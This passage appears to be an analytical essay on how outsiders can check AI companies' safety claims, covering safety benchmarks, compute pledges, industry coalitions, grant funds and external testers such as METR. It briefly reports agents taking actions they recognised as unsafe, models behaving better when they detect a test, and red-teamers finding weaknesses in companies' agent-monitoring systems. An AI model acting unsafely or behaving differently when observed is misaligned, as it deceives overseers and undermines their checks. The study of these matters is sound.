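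Ren and colleagues suggest several reasons capability work gets labeled as safety research. Companies want to look responsible, researchers want grants, and people tend to assume that anything from a safety team is safety research. That assumption could put capability work on a company's list of safety papers even if nobody meant to mislead.

Many alignment researchers, who try to make models do what people intend, would object that a correlation doesn't make their subject unimportant. A model might become more helpful as it gets larger and still pursue the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures persist in larger models, current alignment benchmarks don't capture them. Both may be right, because the problem may be real even if a higher MT-Bench score is no evidence of progress on it.

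The test has limits when applied to a company's output. It covers only benchmarks, so "around half" doesn't mean half of all safety papers. Many papers try a method on one fixed model, where greater capability can't explain an improvement. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general ability, not that the benchmark is good.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a less consistent pattern in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which examined safety benchmarks for AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. On one benchmark, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. Models' scores correlated strongly with general knowledge (0.71) when the researchers measured accuracy on safe and unsafe records together, but weakly (0.16) when they measured only how often a model recognised a safe record as safe.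 The second correlation had been 0.85 across the first nine models they tested. Such correlations can change a great deal as researchers add models, so there is reason for caution about the exact figures Ren and colleagues got from 26 models.

A system can get a high safety score without distinguishing safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour. A program that called every record in R-Judge unsafe would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models tested. On AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best safety score of 18 models. It was also the worst of the 18 at recognising safe records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts, so an agent may score as safer partly because it tried a harmful task and failed.

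*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, on several benchmarks, agents recognised an action as unsafe and took it anyway. This fits Ren and colleagues' results, in which more capable models did worse on tests of behaviour but not on ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge.

Even a benchmark that has nothing to do with capability may say little about harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks that researchers had already defined. And 79% relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which ignore how serious a failure is and how often the situation comes up. They proposed multiplying the failure rate by the frequency of such requests in real use. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse about 5%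 of hateful requests and 15% of sexual ones. But hateful requests made up 0.14% of real conversations and sexual ones 5.9%. By their formula that gives about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hate and about 900 for sexual content, so a threefold difference on the benchmark becomes one of more than a hundredfold in use. (Their own table has a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from the formula.)

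### Staff, computing power and money

Figures on resources come closer to measuring effort, because resources used for safety aren't available for anything else. A chip running a safety experiment can't also be training the next product. But companies seldom publish such figures. The only resource listed on Google's 2025 summary page was money for AI education and training, which is not safety research.

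The best-known exception is OpenAI's pledge in July 2023 to give its new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", to be used over the next four years. The team was meant to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Fortune magazine then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

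That is strong evidence that the team was short of computing power. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI broke the pledge, because the wording was vague. The four years run until the middle of 2027, and OpenAI could count alignment work done elsewhere in the company toward the pledge. It never said how much computing power it had secured by July 2023, so outsiders can't calculate what 20% would be.

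The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because "secured to date" fixed the amount at the level of July 2023 while OpenAI went on buying computing power. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power when it promises 20% of them, and its total doubles every year. By the fourth year it has 800 units, and the 20 it promised are only 2.5% of that. If it spreads the 20 units evenly over the four years, it provides five a year, which is 5% of its total in the first year and about 0.6% in the fourth.

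Staff numbers are easier to understand, and they can show a change that a count of papers would hide. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and that only about 16 remained. This is one former employee's estimate, and it leaves out staff who worked on the safety of existing products. But a running total of papers would have kept rising as they left, because papers often come out months after the work is done and sometimes after the researchers have gone.

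To let outsiders check its safety effort, a company could report how many people worked mainly on safety and how much computing power they used, along with the company-wide totals for the same year. A pledge would need a starting amount, a deadline and a later report of what the company spent. It would also need a definition of safety work, because the labelling problem applies to budgets too. The largest group of papers in Delaney and colleagues' count was about improving human feedback, which also makes products more pleasant to use. A company that counted all such training as safety work could report a very large share without changing how it used its computing power.

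## What does membership of an industry coalition show?

An industry coalition is a body through which companies share information, fund research or write common standards. Several of the nine partners on Google's 2025 summary page are coalitions, and membership is one of the easiest claims on that page to confirm. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, told a US House subcommittee that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). The Partnership on AI is a charity that brings companies together with universities and campaign groups. The partner list in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) has three separate entries for Google: Google, DeepMind and Google.org, the company's charitable arm.

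The claim is true, but readers can learn little from it unless they know what each body asks of its members and how much of their work outsiders can see. The number of names is even less informative, because some of the bodies belong to others. Thorn, a child-protection group, and MLCommons are both on Google's list of nine and are also members of the Partnership on AI.

### What members have to do

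The Forum and the Partnership have very different rules:

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2023 | 2016 |
| Members | Six AI developers | More than 100 companies, charities, universities and other bodies |
| Who may join | Developers of the most capable models that give evidence of safety work | Any organisation whose application the board approves |
| What members pay | Fees, for at least three years; amount not stated | An annual donation from each company; amount not stated |
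| Who governs it | A board with one representative from each member | A board with equal numbers from companies and non-profits |
| Rule for expelling a member | None in its membership criteria | None in its public account of its governance |
| Latest annual income | $3 million (financial year 2025) | $9 million (2024) |

Either body may have a rule on expulsion in its bylaws or contracts.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* defines a "frontier" model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, a high bar for capability that few companies can meet.

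The safety standard is harder to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks and to publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. The company must also give evidence that it supports safety research and that it reviews models throughout their life, in a process that "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a launch. A company could meet that last condition without ever having delayed a launch. The criteria don't provide for publishing the evidence or for reviewing a member whose practice later gets worse. Google helped found the Forum, so no existing body admitted it on the basis of its record.

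Forum members score higher than other developers in independent scorecards. But a coalition that admits only companies with safety programmes would have higher-scoring members even if joining changed nothing.

The Partnership on AI asks less of its members. Its *Transparency and Governance* mentions only one duty for a company once the board has approved it, which is to make an annual donation. This suits an organisation meant to bring together people with opposing interests. The American Civil Liberties Union is a partner alongside Google and Meta, and nobody would take its membership as a sign that it runs its AI systems safely. Readers should be just as cautious about treating a company's membership as a sign of safety.

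### How to check a company's part in a coalition

A reader who wants to know more than whether a company belongs can take six steps, starting with the quickest:

1. Find the company on the coalition's current list of members, and note the date of the list.
2. Find out what role it has, such as founder, board member or ordinary member.
3. Look for its staff among the authors of the coalition's reports and standards.
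4. Read the coalition's tax filings, if it is a US non-profit.
5. Compare any money it promised with the grants it has paid.
6. Look for the promised practice in the company's products.

Google does well on the second step. It has a seat on the Forum's board and shares one with DeepMind on the Partnership's. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists the Forum's six directors. Four of them, including Google DeepMind's Owen Larter, have titles in policy or global affairs, and none has a title in research. But the Forum also reports that biosafety experts from inside and outside its member companies met every two months and helped to shape three of its papers.

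The third step works less well, because the Forum publishes under its own name. By the end of July 2026 it had issued 18 short briefs and five longer technical reports, on subjects from biological risk to the security of AI agents. The list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* gives titles and dates but no authors or companies, so a reader can't tell which members did the work.

A case study of how a company applied a coalition's guidance is better evidence of participation than a logo on a list of partners. The Partnership asked supporters of its framework of responsible practices for synthetic media (images, video and sound made with AI) to write up how they had applied it to a real case, and eighteen organisations did. Google's case study came in the final round, along with studies from two civil-society organisations, Meedan and Code for Africa. It is still the company's own account,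 but it has a named author and a definite subject, and a reader can compare it with the product.

Tax filings show how large a coalition is and whether it is growing. US non-profits must file a yearly return, Form 990, and the Partnership posts its own copy of the 2024 return. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* lists the figures since 2017. The Partnership's income fell from $10.2 million in 2018 to $9.0 million in 2024, while the AI industry grew much larger. It ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, and its net assets dropped from $13.9 million to $6.6 million before recovering slightly in 2024.

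The filings don't show what any one company gave, because US charities can keep donors' names out of the public copy. The Partnership reports that companies supplied 53% of its revenue in 2025. If the share was similar in 2024, its corporate partners together gave between $4 million and $5 million, which is a large part of the Partnership's revenue but a very small sum for Google.

The Forum is smaller still, with revenue that rose from $2 million in the 2024 financial year to $3 million in 2025. The 2025 figure would be $500,000 per member if the six paid equal shares. Unlike the Partnership, which is a charity, the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for business associations. Both kinds of organization have to file Form 990.

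### The AI Safety Fund: money promised and money paid

In October 2023 the Forum's four founding members (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. Grants are among the few coalition activities that outsiders can quantify.

The founders and donors announced a fund of more than $10 million. The first round of grants paid $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, paid a little over $5.2 million to 11. Together, the two rounds paid at least $9.2 million to 23 recipients, an average of about $400,000 each.

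The Forum's other figures don't quite match this total. Its annual report calls the fund a "$12 million initiative", while the director's letter in the same report gives "more than $10m" as the amount already allocated. Meserole repeated the second figure to Congress in June 2026. The difference may be money set aside for later grants or the cost of running the fund, since "allocated" money has not necessarily been paid. As of August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed two rounds and described the rest as "remaining funds". If the fund is $12 million, up to $2.8 million had not reached researchers almost three years after the launch.

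This promise has largely been kept, and reported in more detail than most. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names all 11 second-round recipients and their projects, but not the amount each received. The recipients include the University of Toronto, Morgan State University and FAR.AI, a research organisation. Readers can look up each project in a year or two to see what came of it.

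Some of the fund's work is already in use. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, made the Virology Capabilities Test, which uses 322 questions on practical problems in virus laboratories to measure whether a model could help someone fix an experiment that had gone wrong. Safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions. Another recipient, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but the Forum was holding them back until reviewers decided whether they were safe to release.

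We can learn much less from the fund about Google in particular. The Forum doesn't say how the founders and donors split the cost. If the four companies had supplied the whole $12 million in equal shares, Google's share would be $3 million, a fortieth of the $120 million for AI education listed on its 2025 summary page.

The fund has also become less independent of its corporate donors. In April 2024, the Frontier Model Forum stressed in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. An association that AI developers govern and pay for now manages grants to people who study those developers' models. One second-round recipient is Apollo Research, which Google names as an outside tester of its systems. Researchers who hope for a grant in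 a third round have a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, though nothing suggests that the Forum picked friendly researchers from the more than 100 proposals it received.

### Sharing information in private

The best argument for the Forum is that companies can learn things from each other that they couldn't learn alone. Someone who finds a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, may try it on several companies' models, but each company sees only the attempts on its own. A warning from the first company to notice could save the others weeks. Competitors have good reasons not to share such information, including trade secrets and antitrust law, which limits what rivals may agree. A neutral body with lawyers can set up a channel for these warnings that no company would risk setting up alone.

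It took the Forum 20 months to do this. It had the task from its launch in July 2023, and all its members signed an agreement in March 2025, as it reported in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, such as people trying to steal or tamper with a model;
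- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The only public evidence that members use the channel is the Frontier Model Forum's own account. Its *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had "successfully shared" all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks, and that this had supported their efforts to make models safer. The Forum also reported using the channel to develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful ends. It gave no number of reports, no example of a flaw that one company fixed after a warning from another, and no indication of whether all six took part or two did nearly all the sharing.

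The agreement is voluntary, so a company can sign it and share nothing. In *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, an online discussion of how AI companies share safety research, one participant noted that outsiders couldn't tell how the Forum would enforce the agreement, "if at all", because the full text isn't public. The same person thought the Forum could still do a lot of good. A company's lawyers might let its researchers show sensitive safety work to other developers even if they would never approve a public paper. If that happens, some of the safety research missing from the companies' publication lists is reaching the people who most need it, but outsiders can't count it.

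Secrecy about the content is reasonable, for the same security reasons that lead companies to hold back some safety research. In March 2025 the Forum proposed three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests: some results for everyone, some for trusted experts only, and some for nobody outside the company. This approach is sensible, but it doesn't explain why the Forum withholds totals. It could publish the number of reports each year, the number of members that sent at least one, and the number of reports that led to a fix, without helping attackers. Those three figures would make it possible to disprove a claim such as "Google takes part in information sharing".

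Governments may also learn only what companies choose to tell them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes voluntary briefings between a developer and an agency, which may be informal and depend on "mutual agreement about what is useful to share".

### A standard that no company would write alone

The Forum's most recent product, a scale for rating jailbreaks, is easier to judge because it is public. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, Ferreira (2026) compared it to CVSS, which security teams use to rank software flaws. The scale applies to jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Assessors score each one on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover, then combine the scores into a rating.

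If one company had written such a scale alone, its rivals would have had little reason to adopt it. A rating is useful mainly because it lets different people compare results. If Google called a jailbreak minor and Microsoft called the same one severe, readers couldn't use those ratings to tell which company had the safer model.

The Frontier Model Forum hasn't yet shown that the scale solves this. In *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, the Forum says it will keep testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and whether a higher rating means a greater risk. It is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

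Every member except Meta supplied a statement for the launch, making five of the six. Larter said that Google DeepMind was "glad to have contributed to this initial version", which is a specific claim about a particular document, though he didn't say what the contribution was. Meta may have helped too, but the evidence doesn't support giving all six members equal credit.

The companies' own reports will show whether the Forum has made a difference. If Google's next progress report gives the number of serious jailbreaks that testers found, rated on this scale, and how long they took to fix, the Forum will have changed what readers can check.

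### Labels and grades: looking in the product

When a coalition writes a technical standard, the standard matters more than the list of members. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains a format for a signed record that travels with an image, video or sound file and describes where the file came from. The record helps people only if the program that makes the file attaches it, the platform that carries the file keeps it, and the viewer can see it. A company can do one of these well and fail at the others. Google, for example, could do so because it makes image generators and owns YouTube.

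Google's launch rule doesn't clearly require the C2PA format. In its February 2025 report, Google says an application that generates audiovisual content must include "a robust provenance solution like SynthID". SynthID is Google's watermark, a pattern hidden in the content, so a product could apparently satisfy the rule with the watermark alone. That may be a sound technical choice, because a screenshot loses the record that C2PA attaches to a file but may preserve a pattern in the pixels. But if the watermark is enough, a reader can't tell from Google's membership of C2PA which of its products use the C2PA standard.

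Anyone with accounts on a few platforms can test this. Suppose a tester makes 50 images with a member's generator and confirms that all 50 have the record. The tester uploads them to a platform, where an ordinary viewer sees a label on six, then downloads them and finds the record in 30. The company could truthfully say that it labels 100% of its images, even though a viewer would see a label on 12% of them. A good test therefore reports each rate separately, along with the number of images, the date and the platform. The number of images matters because chance can strongly affect the results of a small sample. If none of the 50 had a visible label, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%.

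Google cites MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark as outside evidence for its Gemma model, but Google is a founding member of MLCommons, so it has a conflict of interest. Such conflicts are hard to avoid altogether, because the companies that know most about testing large models also sell them. The conflict matters most where a member could influence the result, for example by helping to choose the hazards or the mark needed for each grade, or by seeing the questions in advance.

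A published grade limits how much a company can misrepresent its result. If the body lists grades for many models under the same procedure, a reader can check whether the company reported its own grade correctly and compare it with its rivals' grades. Google gave up most of this benefit by leaving out Gemma's grade. To check the result, a reader would need the exact model, the benchmark version and the grade.

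Even with the grade, outsiders would have to trust the marking. To repeat the marking, they would need the questions, the model's answers and the method of judging them. But if all the questions are public, developers can train their models on them, and the benchmark soon stops being a reliable test. The best protection against favouritism is probably to keep some questions secret from both members and outsiders, and to have people with no stake in any of the models run the test.

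The Coalition for Secure AI, which works on protecting AI systems from attack, is the hardest of the five to check this way because customers can't see most of a company's internal security. Readers depend more on named authorship, or on an auditor who has examined that security from inside the company.

### Who sets the agenda, and why members leave

Industry control is a stronger objection to the Forum than to the Partnership. The Forum's members pay for it and fill every seat on its board. The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole told Congress that he would not advocate specific policy measures. In the same testimony, he advised policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information "rather than creating entirely new channels", and asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export law allows. This advice may be good, but it is also what companies would want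 if they preferred voluntary arrangements to a new reporting duty, so it is best read as the industry's view.

The Partnership on AI has more protection against company influence. Half its directors come from outside business, companies can't tie their donations to a particular project, and directors don't decide what its reports conclude. The business seats are also no longer reserved for its founding companies, according to the Partnership's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on Board*.

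Access Now, a digital-rights group, was not satisfied with these rules and resigned publicly in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership, and that it had not found that the Partnership "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". This evidence is unusually useful because it comes from a former member and directly addresses whether membership changes what companies do.

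Access Now's judgement is still only one member's, and it is old. Access Now also disagreed with the Partnership over policy, which better management could not have settled. It wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that enable mass surveillance, and a body that includes companies selling such technology was unlikely to call for one. The Partnership has since published a good deal of guidance, including the synthetic-media cases, but guidance doesn't prove that companies changed their behaviour either.

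The search company Baidu joined the Partnership on AI in 2018 as its only Chinese member. It gave more ordinary reasons for leaving, citing the high fees and its own finances, according to *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI*. Its departure is not evidence of how responsibly it developed AI before or after.

If a coalition can't or won't remove members, companies with poor records can stay, and they have little reason to leave because they get the same logo as everyone else. Researchers have studied this problem in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. A company could make its membership more informative by publishing a short yearly statement for each coalition that lists the staff time and money it contributed, the documents its employees helped to write, and one practice it changed as a result.

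## How much independence do the outside testers named in these reports have?

Google presents outside testing as evidence that it keeps to its own safety rules. Its February 2026 progress report lists three "independent evaluators" (Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode) and says Google also gives early access to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government. Google says this scrutiny "validates that our models adhere to the safety practices" in its Frontier Safety Framework. Unlike membership of a coalition, testing might support that claim, because testers examine the systems themselves.

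The Frontier Safety Framework is Google's published set of rules for models with dangerous capabilities. Its thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model could pose severe risks unless Google takes precautions. Keeping to the framework depends partly on what the model can do and partly on people at Google, who have to run the tests, act on the results and decide whether to launch.

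Suppose a tester spends two weeks trying to get Gemini 3, the model in Google's case study, to help with a cyberattack, and gets nothing useful. That is some evidence that the model is below the cyberattack threshold. It doesn't show whether Google ran its own tests on time, whether the people who approved the launch read the results, or whether anyone could have stopped it. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a launch independently of the company's executives. Testing Gemini can't clarify that, because adhering to practices is something the company does, not the model.

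Google gives few details of the testing. It mentions risk areas "from cyber to harmful manipulation", but where it names the testers, it doesn't say who tested what, how long they had, which safeguards were switched on, or whether anyone found a problem. It quotes none of the four. Google published a separate report on how it measured Gemini 3 against the framework's thresholds and why it judged the model safe to deploy. That report is the natural place to look for details, but it is still Google's account. A statement from each tester about what it did and whether it agrees with the word "validates" would be stronger evidence.

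The testing probably took place, since Google names organisations that could deny it. The details Google provides support a more modest claim, such as "outside groups tested Gemini 3 for some of the dangers our framework covers".

### What decides how much a test proves

METR, a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models, often prints the terms of its access at the top of its reports. Those terms can vary a lot even between the same two organisations, as they did across METR's three pieces of work on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's argument that models with the wrong goals were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The largest of the three, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D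 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research.

| | Mythos 5.1 test, September | Misalignment review, October | Research assessment, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Anthropic's benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 interviews |
| Use of the model | 10 business days | None | None for unreleased models |
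| Anthropic's rights over the text | Could review and edit it | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact non-public information |
| What Anthropic removed | Not stated | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Payment is the most familiar threat to independence. METR wasn't paid to test Mythos 5.1. It runs on donations, though it accepts free access and computing credits from AI companies. Its *Updates* page records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. With that much money, METR doesn't need a contract from Anthropic, but it does need Anthropic's permission to see unpublished data, and Anthropic could choose a gentler evaluator next time.

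According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine, or depend on it financially or operationally. One of the evaluators it names is SecureBio, a biosecurity group that received a grant from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic helped set up. One grant falls well short of dependence, but readers could judge such cases better if every evaluator published the share of its income that comes from AI companies.

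Time matters because rare failures take many attempts to find. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 attempts at some task, a tester who makes 500 attempts has about a 39% chance of seeing it. The tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. The version matters too, because a company may keep adjusting a model after testing ends, and the results then describe a slightly different model from the one the public gets.

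A test with a product's safety filters on measures how well the model and the filters work together, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who got round the filters or stole the model. Google defines its thresholds by what a model could do "if unmitigated", so a tester who had only the filtered product could not confirm that Gemini 3 was below them, because the filters alone might account for a low result.

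Testers also learn more if they can read a model's reasoning as well as its answers, as METR could with Mythos 5.1. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a tester who sees only the answers could easily miss that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may be aware of evaluations more often than the company believes.

Even so, METR based its Mythos 5.1 assessment mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. An outsider in that position can check whether the company's conclusion follows from the data, but has little way to learn what the company left out. METR acknowledged this weakness when it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), warning that its practices would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

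The right to publish can matter even when the company blocks nothing. Anthropic removed nothing from the misalignment review, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text, but Anthropic could have blocked publication of their work. If a company with a veto allows five reviews and blocks a sixth, readers have no reason to suspect the sixth exists. For the November assessment, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material, so readers knew evidence was missing even though they couldn't see it.

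### Survey answers on outside testing

Few companies publish their testing terms as METR does, so the Future of Life Institute asked for them. Six of the 34 questions in its survey for the summer 2026 index were about external safety testing before release. Of the nine companies in the index, five answered (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) and four did not (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral). Readers have only the public record for those four, but the lack of a reply isn't evidence that nobody outside the company tested its models.

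Survey answers are still self-reports, but a survey makes omissions easier to see. A company can name four testers in its own report and stop there, but readers can see when it has skipped a survey question. If it answers, the tester can contradict it.

The index also has separate indicators for "independent review of safety evaluations" and "pre-deployment external safety testing". This is sensible because a reviewer who reads a company's evaluations can find a badly designed test or a conclusion that doesn't follow, while a tester who works only with the model may find a dangerous behaviour and never learn that the company's own tests missed it.

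### Checking what a company does

Outsiders can test a company's practices as well as its models, but to test practices they have to work inside the company. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October another METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Such tests can give direct evidence for or against a claim such as "we monitor our agents".

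An outsider can also examine the company's argument. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of 16 staff about what the model could do, which METR considered too small and too crudely worded to be much evidence about overall risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to withhold it from the public.

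METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic could therefore have truthfully written that METR agreed with its conclusion. When a company reports that an outside body "agreed" with or "validated" its findings, it is worth checking whether that body accepted the company's evidence or only its conclusion.

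The review also seems to have had some influence. METR published its original review together with an updated one that covered the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Comparing the two gives readers better evidence of influence than a company's statement that outside feedback was valuable.

It helped that Anthropic had made a definite claim. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that AI companies don't generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. She works at METR but was writing in her own name. "Our models adhere to safety practices" is a good example of the kind of claim she criticises, because it is hard to think of a test result that would prove it false.

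### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside check on a company's report covered a single number. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included a section on AI that speeds up AI research. The worry is that models that help build their successors could improve faster than people can make them safe, and Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

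In the public version of the report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes as less definite. In that version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

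The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, and two was the figure in the company's threshold. Anthropic did acknowledge some doubt in the public version. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had lowered its confidence because its most concrete tests had begun to "saturate", meaning that models scored too near the top for further gains to show. But Anthropic didn't say there that it thought it might already have passed two.

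According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was right that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but it was plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost three months after Anthropic's report came out. Companies that release new models every few weeks may have replaced the models under review by then.

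The review was part of the larger assessment of Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October and was unpaid. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what the company shared, which included measurements from different stages of training, the computing power used in each area, scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR called the access "unprecedented". But Brinsa notes that Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

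Most of the team, though not all of it, judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The main evidence they could publish was an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Estimate from the benchmark index | Speed relative to the earlier period |
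|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offered for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, and if the overall rate had exactly doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. Small differences in method or definition can therefore put the result above or below two.

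Nobody could have done this work from outside. Mowshowitz points out that with only the released models, a sceptic could argue that there had been one jump and no lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

Readers saw much less of the evidence than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details could help its rivals go faster. The redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the research down again, which many readers would have wanted most. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

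Anthropic's reason is serious, because anyone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly should not want one company's methods for going faster given to the others. But the same details are worth a lot of money, and Anthropic alone decided what to remove, so readers can't tell how much of the missing material was dangerous rather than just commercially valuable. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

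That judgement mattered a lot because METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Another evaluator with the same access might have reached a different figure.

METR's conclusions are still worth taking seriously. Although Anthropic controlled the evidence, METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, and it published a finding that made the company's August wording look too reassuring. It also provided assurance, meaning that it examined the evidence and then stated whether a particular claim held. Google's sentence about its testers includes no such statement from any of them. However, METR's finding does not cover the rest of Anthropic's report, and other evaluators would have to examine the other sections in similar depth before anyone could call the whole report checked.

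In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's assessment showed that the company had already met it, though she hadn't worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted text. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The filing came five days after METR published, but this doesn't prove that METR caused the change. The filing also doesn't settle the dispute about July.

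### Microsoft's university alliance

Microsoft makes a newer claim of outside scrutiny: an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities. Universities have some advantages as testers. Their researchers usually want to publish, and many have permanent posts that don't depend on a software company's goodwill. But the figure counts institutions, and a single researcher at each would be enough to reach 18. An outsider could look for:

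1. the names of the universities and of the researcher in charge at each;
2. who pays for the work, and what other money those research groups receive from Microsoft;
3. which products and versions the researchers test, for how long, and whether they can switch off the safeguards;
4. whether they may publish without Microsoft's approval, and what they have published so far;
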